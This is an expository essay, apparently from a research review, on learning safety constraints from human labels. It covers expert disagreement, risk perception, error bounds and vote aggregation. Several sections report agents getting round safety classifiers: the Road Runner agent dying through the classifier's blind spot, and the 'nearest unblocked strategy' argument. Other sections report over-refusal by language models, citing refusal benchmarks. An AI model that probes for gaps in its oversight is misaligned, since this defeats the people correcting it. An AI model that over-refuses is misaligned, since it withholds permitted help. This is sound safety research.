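Wang and colleagues propose treating the two sets of labels as different kinds of expertise instead of grading the crowd's labels against the specialists'. That is reasonable for politics and bias, but we should still ask who is right. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, a pharmacist's label is better than a majority vote. A company could find out what its specialists' labels mean by asking them separately whether a reply could hurt somebody and whether it breaks a company rule. In these data, one label covers both questions. The data also don't include the specialists' backgrounds,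 and with a single label for each conversation, nobody can tell how often two specialists would have agreed.

### Specialists who disagree with one another

Psychiatrists should be better than almost anyone at recognising a dangerous reply to a suicidal user. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, gave to invented mental-health messages. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as the severity of potential harm, correctness and empathy.

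The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between the raters or from error. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.40 indicate poor agreement. The psychiatrists' coefficients ranged from 0.087, for whether a reply was clear about the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. The coefficient was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood.

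The psychiatrists may have agreed on many cases despite these low figures. Suppose two people judge the same 100 pans and each calls four of them hot, but not the same four. They agree on 92 pans, yet a measure that corrects for chance would put their agreement slightly below zero. The low score is reasonable because they never agreed on which pans were dangerous, and a constraint has to identify those pans correctly.

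Something similar may have happened with the harm ratings. The strictest psychiatrist's averages for severity and likelihood were 4.73 and 4.78, so most of the scores were near the top of the scale. Jafari and colleagues describe the scale in two incompatible ways, once with 5 as the best score and once with higher scores meaning more harm. If 5 was the best, this psychiatrist thought nearly all the replies were close to harmless, and there was little real variation for raters to agree on.

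The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies on the most dangerous subjects, where people might expect professional training to matter most. Their ratings differed from their average by 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

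Interviews explained part of the disagreement. One psychiatrist first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat and never seek help. The strictest gave high marks for clarity about limits only if the chatbot had said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on that factor. A colleague who considered a referral to professional help sufficient gave many of the same replies a 4.

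Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not resolve their disagreement. This conclusion fits the dispute about disclaimers well, since that dispute concerns what a chatbot owes its users. It fits the worry about cold replies less well, because whether such replies drive people away is a prediction that researchers could test by following what users do next. Psychiatrists who rate isolated replies never get that information. Prediction in this field is difficult even when the patient is present, and Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgments of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

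The psychiatrists also did not separate how severe a harm would be from how likely it was. Their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91, although a severe harm can easily be unlikely. They seem to have formed one overall impression of risk and used it for both ratings.

Three psychiatrists trained in the United States are a small sample, and because each rated every reply only once, we don't know whether they would give the same ratings again. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, who were almost evenly split on safety, empathy and correctness. The audience at a talk about disagreement isn't a random sample, but the poll makes it less likely that the original three were unusual.

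Experts in biological risk show a similar spread. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) studied how people judge dual-use research, meaning research that someone could misuse to cause harm. They recruited 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM, an international synthetic biology competition. Participants assessed up to four projects from past competitions, including one that used insects to deliver protective viruses to crops and one that engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms.

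The experts' risk ratings varied as much as the students'. For two of the projects, the ratings covered four of the five possible scores, even though only eight to eleven experts assessed each project. Two experts who reviewed the same project agreed, on average, on only about five of eight possible precautions. Of the eight experts who gave recommendations on the insect project, two would have stopped it. US policy requires the institutions it covers to use panels of at least five reviewers for such decisions. If those eight experts are typical, a random panel of five would have a 24% chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the project.

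On average, the experts rated the risk lower than the students did (2.32 against 2.93 on a five-point scale). Most of the gap came from psilocybin, which the experts rated 1.80 and the students 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, the label depends on the definition as much as on the danger, as it did with the fireworks.

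Several features of the study probably exaggerate the disagreement. An earlier panel had picked the projects because they raised some concern, and competition rules had excluded the most dangerous kinds of work, so few cases were clear-cut. The reviewers also worked alone and could not question the teams. The study shows that expertise did not make answers more uniform, but it cannot show whether the experts were more accurate than the students, because nobody knows how risky the projects really were.

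### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

People who agree on the probability and severity of harm can still disagree about whether to stop a project. Some may be willing to accept more risk than others.

*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) gives the best-known account of how lay people and experts differ in judging risk. In the surveys behind it, experts, students and members of two civic groups rated thirty activities and technologies on nine qualities, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the effects are delayed, and how much dread the activity or technology inspires. All four groups gave similar ratings on these qualities. They rated nuclear power, for example, as involuntary, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. Experts' judgments of overall risk, however, mostly followed the expected number of deaths per year, while lay people also gave weight to dread, unfamiliarity and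 lack of control.

On this account, a layperson who rates a technology as riskier than its death toll suggests may be considering more than deaths, rather than making a mistake. A father might accept a small chance of burning his child while he cooks, yet reject an even smaller chance that a robot will burn the child. He understands and controls the risk from his own cooking, whereas a company brought the robot's risk into his home.

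Sunstein (2001) is much less sympathetic in *The Laws of Fear*, arguing that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, supports his argument. According to Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, experts in a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public was more worried about chemical waste and water pollution and ranked indoor air pollution much lower. Some people may have cared more about waste because a company had imposed it on them, but a family that ignores radon because it has never heard of the gas isn't expressing a value.

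The contrast between experts and the public may be exaggerated. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to affect risk judgments, so an apparent effect of training might have come from age or sex, for example. The review weakens the claim that experts are better judges, but nine flawed studies can't establish that the two groups are equally good. It also covers broad judgments of risk, not technical questions such as how long a pan stays hot.

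In later work, experts do not consistently see more or less risk than lay people. Experts saw less risk than students in Greene and colleagues' study, but Song and Zhang (2022), in *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry*, found that technical experts saw more risk than miners among 402 people connected with mining in China. On average, the experts rated the risk of accidents at 3.71 and the risk of occupational disease at 4.14, compared with 3.55 and 3.90 for miners. Managers rated the risk of accidents highest of any group, at 3.88.

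Another argument for listening to lay people is that those who will bear a risk have standing to say whether it is acceptable, even if they judge its size inaccurately. Greene and colleagues apply this to dual-use research. They argue that decisions about research that could harm the public should match the public's tolerance for risk, just as air safety regulators should consider how much risk passengers are willing to run. Experts who apply very different standards cannot all be matching that tolerance. The US National Academies add a practical reason, which is that people who do not share the assumptions behind a risk analysis may reject even a high-quality analysis as illegitimate.

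The miners face the accidents themselves, yet they rated the risk lower than the managers and the experts did. Perhaps they had grown used to it, or knew things about the mine that the academics did not. Either way, having a right to decide about a risk doesn't make a person good at estimating it, so standing and accuracy have to be considered separately. An engineer can tell a family that the robot will probably burn somebody once in 100,000 deliveries. Engineering training doesn't qualify someone to decide for the family whether to accept that risk, but the family needs the figure to decide sensibly.

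The argument from standing also gives lay judges less support than it first appears to, because the person judging may not be the person at risk. A paid annotator in another country who labels videos of the robot may recognise harm well, but bears none of the risk in this kitchen. The child bears most of it and is too young to judge, so the parents have to decide on the child's behalf. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot for instructions for a nerve agent might accept the risk, but the people who would breathe in the agent have not agreed to that risk.

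## How do errors in a learned constraint differ from errors in a learned reward?

Some labels will be wrong whoever provides them, so both learned constraints and learned rewards will contain errors. A learned reward that is slightly off everywhere makes the robot slightly worse at its job, whereas a learned constraint that wrongly permits a single movement may lead the robot to burn a child.

### A reward that is slightly wrong

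Suppose a learned reward function is never wrong by more than ε, for any action in any state, and the robot predicts the effects of its actions perfectly. The error in the total reward of any one policy is then at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

This is a special case of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, also work out how much a robot loses by optimising the imperfect version. Call the truly best policy π* and the policy that looks best under the learned reward π̂. The learned reward may undervalue π* by up to ε/(1 − γ) and overvalue π̂ by the same amount. Since π̂ has to look at least as good as π*, the true difference between them is limited:

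J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a perfect run is worth 100 points. With an ε of 0.01, the robot loses at most 2 points, and halving ε halves this maximum loss.

A tiny error in the learned reward can still make the robot switch abruptly between two nearly tied routes. But it can only reverse the order of routes whose true rewards are close, so the robot loses little reward by switching.

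The lemma usually defines ε as the largest error over all states and actions, as in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), so a small average error does not give the same protection.

### A constraint that is slightly wrong

A limit on average cost keeps some of this gradual behaviour. If the learned cost is always within ε of the true cost, a policy that meets the limit d under the learned cost has a true cost of at most d + ε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers as before, the true cost exceeds d by at most 1. That hardly matters if d is 25, as in Safety Gymnasium, but if d is 0.05, the true cost could be 21 times the limit.

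When a constraint gives only a yes or a no, a small error can change behaviour abruptly rather than gradually. Suppose a robot forbids any movement that a classifier estimates has more than a 0.5 probability of burning the child. For one shortcut, the correct probability is 0.51, but the classifier gives 0.49. Because of this 0.02 error, the robot takes the shortcut on every delivery instead of never taking it, and about half of those deliveries burn the child.

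False prohibitions can also have abrupt effects. In the ten-square kitchen, if the constraint wrongly forbids one square in the top row, the robot uses the bottom row and loses nothing. If it also wrongly forbids a square in the bottom row, the robot cannot deliver the dinner.

People usually measure a classifier by how often it is right, which is a different quantity from ε. A classifier that is right 99% of the time may be completely wrong the other 1%, so the reward bound gives no reason to expect it to cause only 1% of the harm.

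### How optimisation finds false permissions

A classifier that misses 1% of unsafe actions would block about 99 out of 100 unsafe actions chosen at random. But a robot that maximises reward takes the highest-reward action that the classifier allows, which may be one of the unsafe actions it misses.

If 200 unsafe actions each pay better than any safe one, a single miss among them is enough to make the robot act unsafely. When the misses are independent, the probability of at least one is

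1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

With ten such actions the probability would be about 10%, and with a thousand it would be almost 100%. To bring it down to 5% for 200 actions, the classifier would have to miss no more than about one unsafe action in 3,900.

In practice, misses tend to come in groups. A classifier that relies on a thermal camera might miss every movement of a hot pan with a tea towel over it. In the extreme case, the classifier has a 1% chance of missing all 200 actions and a 99% chance of missing none. The expected number of misses is still two, but the chance of at least one miss falls from 87%, when misses are independent, to 1%. If the actions form twenty groups of ten, and the classifier misses whole groups at a time, that chance is 18%.

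Correlated errors therefore make a gap less likely but larger. A robot exploring the kitchen will come across a large gap sooner than a small one, and if engineers block one action inside it, others remain. If a company installs the same classifier in 10,000 kitchens, all of them will have the same gap.

Adding a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two classifiers each miss 1% of forbidden actions independently, both will miss only one in 10,000, which reduces the 87% to about 2%. If both learned from people who think a pan is cool once it stops sizzling, the second may add almost nothing.

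*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an essay on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, explains why gaps in a constraint may lie where they do the most damage. In its example, designers tell an AI to make people happy and then forbid it to administer heroin. The ban doesn't change the AI's reason for choosing heroin, so the AI looks for another drug with a similar effect that the ban doesn't cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the forbidden behaviour probably earned a high reward, and that similar behaviours may too. For the same reason, a kitchen robot forbidden to carry a hot pan through the child's square could stand in the next square and swing the pan across the child's square.

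The argument applies only if the AI is searching for ways to reach a goal, there are too many alternatives for anyone to check, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, designers can check all nine squares and be sure that a ban on the centre has no loophole. According to the essay, people often respond to a new law by doing the nearest thing that is still legal, but they are a poor analogy for algorithms.

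One recommendation is to list what an AI may do instead of what it may not do. Constraint inference sometimes does this unintentionally, when it forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. That leaves fewer gaps for a search to find, but it also creates many false prohibitions.

### An agent that found a gap

In a small experiment reported in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), two of the researchers watched agents learn three Atari video games and blocked any action that was about to cause an outcome they had defined as a catastrophe. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained to imitate their decisions took over. The researchers set its threshold low, accepting false alarms to avoid misses.

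In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The classifier blocked every attempt, even by an agent that had previously received rewards for going there. It also blocked every catastrophe in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own barriers. Both prohibitions are simple, more like forbidding a square in noughts and crosses than forbidding actions that cause burns in a kitchen.

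In Road Runner, the agent had to avoid dying on the first level, but dying at the right moment let it repeat part of that level, where it scored more than it would on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the classifier missed this because the corner looks different from the rest of the screen. The agent then died almost as often as one with no oversight.

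The classifier's misses were correlated because one blind spot allowed the same death repeatedly. The researchers also found mistakes in its 20,000 labelled training frames. They spent 20 minutes correcting these and retrained the classifier, and the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This was a large improvement, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames on average. An evaluation early in training would have missed the problem, because the agent had not yet found the corner.

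Collecting enough examples of rare catastrophes takes a lot of labeling time. The Pong classifier learned from 120 catastrophes. The agent attempted one about every 166 observations, and each label took 0.8 seconds, so labeling took roughly four hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that it would have taken 110 days if the agent had attempted only one catastrophe in 100,000 observations.

"Trial without Error" also reports experiments that penalised catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile, but the agents kept causing them. In Pong, the probability that the agent assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten as it continued to learn, apparently because it forgot how bad the outcome was. So even when the reward is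 right, the agent may fail to optimise it.

One argument for putting the prohibition into the reward is that it may take less data to learn. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares inferring a correction to the reward with inferring a separate cost function. Its upper bound on the data required is larger for the separate cost function by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 when γ is 0.99. But the paper also shows that a reward correction can fail to keep a robot safe in a new environment, where different rewards or movements may outweigh it. The robot with the penalty of 1.5 fails in this way when the detour gets longer. A separate cost function continues to protect the dangerous states that the two environments share.

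Errors in a reward can be catastrophic too. The deaths in Road Runner required both a gap in the classifier and a game score that rewarded dying. A learned reward can have a similar fault. An algorithm that learns from recordings in which nobody gets burned may assign a burn a reward of about zero. If the correct reward is −1,000, ε is 1,000, and with γ at 0.99 the bound permits a loss of 200,000. The bound guarantees a small loss only if the error is small everywhere, and we cannot use recordings to check this for situations they do not contain.

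### Rare accidents and average costs

Some errors in a learned constraint come from the type of question people answered. Comparisons reveal the order of the costs much better than their size. The order is enough for an agent that only maximises reward and always knows what its actions will do, because it picks the top option. An agent that must keep its average cost under a limit also needs the size of each cost.

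Li and colleagues study what happens when accidents are rare and severe. In navigation tasks, for instance, a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to hit others, so a few episodes have very high costs. Giving these episodes very high scores barely improves the fit of a Bradley-Terry model. When one episode scores five points above another, the model already predicts that people will judge it worse 99.3% of the time, and increasing the gap to fifty points would raise that figure by less than one percentage point.

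Suppose a policy makes ten deliveries and their average cost must not exceed 20. Eight cost 5 each and two cost 100 each, so the average is 24 and the policy is unsafe. A learned model that uses a score of 0 to mark the limit might score the eight safe deliveries −1 each and the two unsafe ones +3.5 each. Every score is on the correct side of zero, but the average is −0.1, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

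To correct this, Li and colleagues add a "dead zone" of width δ above zero. During training, a safe episode still only has to score below 0, but an unsafe one now has to score above δ. The training algorithm minimises

−ln σ(−Ĉ) for an episode labelled safe

−ln σ(Ĉ − δ) for an episode labelled unsafe

An unsafe episode that scores 1 normally gets an upward push of σ(−1), or 0.27. Setting δ to 1 increases the push to σ(0), or 0.5. If this raised the two unsafe deliveries from +3.5 to +4.5, the average would be +0.1, and the model would correctly classify the policy as breaking the limit.

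The researchers start with δ at 1 and later adjust it so that the share of episodes the model classifies as unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe. They also add a term that favors more widely spread scores. In one navigation task, adding this term raised the agent's final reward from 20.7 to 23.4 with almost no effect on its true cost.

The experiments used simulated robots, and the table gives average reward followed by true average cost for the three navigation tasks. The second column shows an agent trained on the true cost. The other agents learned their constraints from script-generated labels, and RLSF is the method that copies an episode's label onto every step.

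| Task (cost limit) | True cost known | Bradley-Terry alone | With dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 5.78 / 8.20 |
| Pushing an object (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.07 / 20.05 |
| Pressing buttons (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | 8.73 / 37.51 | −2.01 / 4.26 |

The Bradley-Terry model exceeded the cost limit in all three tasks. In the goal task, its learned cost was 0.12, close to the limit of zero, while the true cost was 35% too high. The version with the dead zone stayed within the limit in every task and lost little reward except in the pushing task. Accuracy would have been a poor guide to which model to trust, since in the button task the Bradley-Terry model classified 82% of episodes correctly and the version with the dead zone only 80%.

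I see the dead zone as an adjustable safety margin. Li and colleagues prove that it raises the scores of unsafe episodes and so makes high scores more common, but adding a constant to those scores would do the same. An episode is labeled "unsafe" whether its cost is 30 or 300, so the model cannot learn from the label how severe an accident was. The margin also needs tuning, since setting δ to 2 made the agent too cautious. Still, the learned distribution of costs came much closer to the true one, and the method worked on all six robot tasks they tried.

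Those tests assumed that the labels were correct. In a preliminary test with human judgments, the researchers trained a small language model on the Safe RLHF data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the model's win rate for harmlessness was 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for the original Safe RLHF method.

### When to forbid an action

A classifier that outputs a probability needs a threshold for deciding when to forbid an action. One half is a natural choice if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but allowing an action that burns a child is much worse than forbidding a safe action and causing a detour.

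Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, c_fp the cost of a false prohibition and c_fn the cost of a false permission. Forbidding the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_fp, because the robot loses something only if the action was safe. Allowing it has an expected cost of p·c_fn. Forbidding is therefore better when p·c_fn is greater than (1 − p)c_fp, which rearranges to

p > c_fp / (c_fp + c_fn)

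If a needless detour has a penalty of 1 and a burn has a penalty of 99, the robot should forbid any action with more than a 1% chance of causing a burn. For an action with a 2% chance, allowing it gives an average penalty of 1.98 and forbidding it gives 0.98. For an action with a 0.5% chance, the figures are 0.495 and 0.995, so the robot should allow it.

Even when it works perfectly, this rule blocks many safe actions. If 1,000 actions each have a 2% chance of causing a burn, it forbids all of them to prevent about 20 burns. That is about 49 false prohibitions for every burn prevented, which is the right decision given how much worse a burn is here than a false prohibition.

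A 1% threshold requires very accurate probabilities. If annotators mislabel one action in five, they will call a safe action unsafe about 20% of the time. A classifier trained to reproduce their labels would put every action above the threshold, and the robot would never move. Before using the threshold, engineers would have to estimate how often the annotators are wrong and correct for it.

A probability of 0.5% can be accurate on average across all the actions that receive it and still be too low for the ones that an optimising robot picks. The robot picks the actions with the highest reward, and in a kitchen those are often shortcuts past the child. Engineers should therefore check the probabilities on the actions that a trained robot chooses, and check them again after further training.

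Saunders and colleagues suggest a more practical way to set the threshold, starting very low, so that the classifier blocks many actions, and raising it until the agent can learn its task. This avoids having to quantify how bad a catastrophe would be. But the risk the agent may take then depends on how difficult the task is, rather than on how serious a burn would be.

### The harm done by false prohibitions

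Under the 99 to 1 ratio, a false prohibition counts as a minor nuisance, but it is often more serious than that. RLSF kept the button-pressing robot's cost at about a tenth of the limit, but the robot's reward was negative, so it was useless for its task.

In language models, false prohibitions usually take the form of over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models have become better at this. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models 5,914 benign prompts, mostly from over-refusal benchmarks, in August 2026 and found the classic test sets "close to saturated", so they can show only small differences between current models.

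*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests refusals in specialist work with 47 sets of three questions about protein design. The questions in each set ask for the same kind of help, but one concerns a harmless human protein, one a protein from a dangerous organism such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one a protein from the most tightly controlled category, which includes toxins. In May 2026, refusal rates across all the questions ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% among 19 models. Some of the questions arguably deserve caution, so these rates don't measure over-refusal alone. But the prompts were identical, so the companies' models clearly had very different thresholds for refusing.

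A refusal rate also doesn't separate how cautious a model is from how well it recognises danger. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated Youden's J, which subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than earlier versions of Claude but was no better at detecting the dangerous questions, and its score was 65% lower.

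Refusals do more damage in projects with many steps, because one refusal can stop the whole project. If a model wrongly refuses 5% of steps, independently, and any refusal stops the project, it will fail to finish about 40% of ten-step projects. Similarly, in the search for false permissions, one miss among many actions is enough to cause harm.

Over-refusal can also affect people with the best reasons to ask. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) studied small language models that legal institutions could run on their own computers for criminal cases. Citing legal authority in the prompt made the models refuse more often. The paper also cites a cybersecurity study in which telling a model that the work was authorised had the same effect. This may be because such statements make a request sound more serious. An investigator who has to read threats, or a security engineer who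 has to test an attack, then gets less help if they explain why.

In an emergency, a false prohibition can be as harmful as a false permission. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe was a prohibition of this kind. Suppose the hot pan has fallen on the floor beside the child, and only the kitchen robot is close enough to take it away. The rule that a hot pan must stay a metre from the child stops the robot from lifting it. If leaving the pan there is as bad as a mistake in moving it, both harms are 99, and the threshold rises from 1% to 50%. A robot with a fixed 1% threshold would leave the pan on the floor if lifting it had a 2% chance of burning the child, even though the child could touch it at any moment.

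## Whose judgment counts when people disagree?

Engineers need one estimate of the chance of harm before they can apply a 1% threshold, but people who watch the same delivery often disagree about whether it was safe. Suppose the robot carries a hot pan past the child, 80 centimetres away. The grandmother calls this safe and the child's father calls it unsafe. One of them may have misjudged the distance. They may have understood the question differently, with the grandmother judging whether the pan touched the child and the father judging whether it could have. Or they may agree on the distance and the question, but the father may accept less risk than the grandmother does.

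These explanations call for different responses. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, recommends better training and checks where people make mistakes, clearer rules where the instructions are ambiguous, and deliberation where people hold different values. A majority vote ignores which explanation applies, and with only a few judges nobody can work it out afterwards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which analyses hate-speech labels from three annotators per post, points out that when two annotators outvote the third, the third may have a different threshold for hate speech or may have misread the post.

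Asking again can help show why people disagree. People often correct a careless mistake when they watch the video a second time, and a misunderstanding should disappear when the question states exactly what to judge. A disagreement that remains after both steps is more likely to be about values, although it could also be about facts, such as how hard the arm can brake.

It is easy to write a question that raters interpret differently. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 people rate how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought others would find them. The raters consistently expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. If the question had asked only whether an image was harmful, two people with identical views could have given different answers because one was thinking of strangers. The raters also disagreed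 about what they were judging. One image showed a sleeping man covered in what the prompt called red paint. Twenty-eight raters marked it as violent and four as not harmful, and one commented that the answer depended on whether people saw the description.

### Inferring the rules that people follow

Asking people to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't report accurately how they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues infer each person's rules from the labels alone. They had a language model list everything relevant to safety in a large set of conversations, then merged the results into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A program marks which concepts each text contains. An algorithm then looks for short rules that reproduce one person's labels:

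unsafe if (A and B) or (C and D) or …

Each letter stands for a concept, and a text that matches no rule counts as safe. Because everyone's rules use the same concepts, the researchers can compare two people by listing the rules that only one of them follows.

To check whether inferred rules reflect differences in judgment, the researchers told a language model to label texts while treating weapons as safe, and then again while treating drugs as safe. The inferred rules revealed the difference. Across five language models acting as annotators, the rules reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels, but they caught only 47% to 78% of the texts that the models had labeled unsafe. Such rules are accurate enough to show where people disagree, but a constraint made of them would permit many texts that the annotator considered unsafe.

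The researchers then applied the method to people, using DICES, which contains the 350 chatbot conversations from the earlier comparison of crowd raters and specialists. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* that most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. In this one, every rater judged every conversation, so researchers can study each rater separately.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues class this as a mistake, because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. But Aroyo and colleagues describe questions about whether "the conversation" contained harm, shown on a screen that highlighted only the last reply, so the instructions may have been at fault. The Apple study describes using all 123 raters, so the ratings may also include some from the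 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues considered careless.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The specialists had passed these replies, but the policy did not clearly cover them. A company could settle the matter with a new rule, but whoever wrote it would have to decide, for example, whether politely changing the subject is an adequate response to racism, which is partly a question of values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear policy and differing values overlap in this way. They also say that their method shows what people disagree about, but not why.

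### Differences between groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework to Assess (Dis)agreement Among Diverse Rater Groups*, tested whether disagreement in DICES was related to raters' age, gender or race. For each group, they divided the raters' agreement within the group by their agreement with raters outside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group has a shared view. They repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters and recalculated the ratio to see how often chance alone would produce such a result.

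Neither age nor gender had a significant effect alone. When the researchers combined race with gender, White men had the highest ratio, 1.26, and were the only group whose ratio remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for all raters. Asian women had a ratio of 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders almost twice as much as with one another. Each of these two groups had only nine people, so neither result is strong evidence about White men or Asian women in general. Half of the 20 groups had ratios below 1.

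Larger collections of data also suggest that demographics are a poor guide to what an individual thinks. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. On average, age, gender and ethnicity together explained about 5% of the variation between raters, and raters' cultural region also explained about 5%.

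Group differences can still decide particular cases. At the rates given earlier for the "lynching tree" conversation, a majority of five randomly chosen Black raters would call the chatbot's reply unsafe about 85% of the time, compared with about 39% for five randomly chosen White raters. When Oesterling and colleagues inferred rules for each demographic group, most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had judged safe. In one conversation where groups differed, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot later replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

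### Five judges with one blind spot

Suppose 5% of the actions that the kitchen robot might take are unsafe, and five people judge every action. Each person misses 30% of the unsafe actions and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. As before, the robot should forbid any action with more than a 1% chance of harm.

Before anybody votes, the odds of harm are 1 to 19. A judge is seven times as likely to flag an unsafe action as a safe one (70% against 10%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 7. A judge is a third as likely to call an unsafe action safe (30% against 90%), so each "safe" divides the odds by 3. If the judges make their mistakes independently, the odds after k flags are

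(1/19) × 7^k × (1/3)^(5−k)

The chance of harm is 0.45% when one of the five judges flags an action and 8.7% when two do. Two flags are therefore enough to forbid the action, even though the other three judges called it safe and majority rule would let the robot go ahead.

Now suppose all five judge a pan's heat by its sizzle, so they always give the same answer. Their five votes contain no more information than one. If they all say "safe", the odds of harm are 1/19 × 1/3, or 1 to 57, which is a 1.7% chance. The robot should therefore forbid the action despite the unanimous vote. An engineer who assumed the judges were independent would calculate a 0.02% chance, about 80 times too low.

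In this extreme case, the panel is useless because the chance of harm is above 1% whatever the judges say. Adding even fifty judges would not help unless at least one of them used a thermometer instead of listening for the sizzle. Real panels usually fall between full independence and complete overlap. Engineers can estimate the overlap by testing the judges on actions with known outcomes and counting how often several judges miss the same ones.

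### Who loses under each rule

The table shows the errors for 10,000 actions, of which 500 are unsafe. The first three rows assume independent judges.

| When the robot forbids an action | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| At least three flags (majority rule) | 82 | 81 |
| At least two flags | 15 | 774 |
| At least one flag (a veto for any judge) | 1 | 3,890 |
| Any of these rules, if the judges always agree | 150 | 950 |

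If a false permission counts as 99 and a false prohibition as 1, the weighted errors total about 8,200 under majority rule, about 2,300 under a two-flag rule and about 4,000 under a veto.

Majority rule works against people who recognise a danger that most judges miss, and against anyone whom that danger harms. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement when training language models, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. Part of this gain may have come from having more data, since each reply had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to one.

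A veto protects people with unusual knowledge, but it can also block safe actions that other people need. This happens more often as the number of judges grows. If 104 independent raters each wrongly flagged 10% of safe actions, almost every safe action would get at least one flag. False flags can also accumulate within one person's answers. In DICES, a rater who answered "yes" to any of 16 safety questions counted as calling the conversation unsafe. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to each question 2% of the time, independently, would reject about 28% of harmless conversations.

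Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, which is close to giving each group a veto. One careless rater has less influence than under an individual veto, because each group's rules come from a majority within the group. But the added rules can only mark a text as unsafe, so each added group can add false prohibitions but not remove any.

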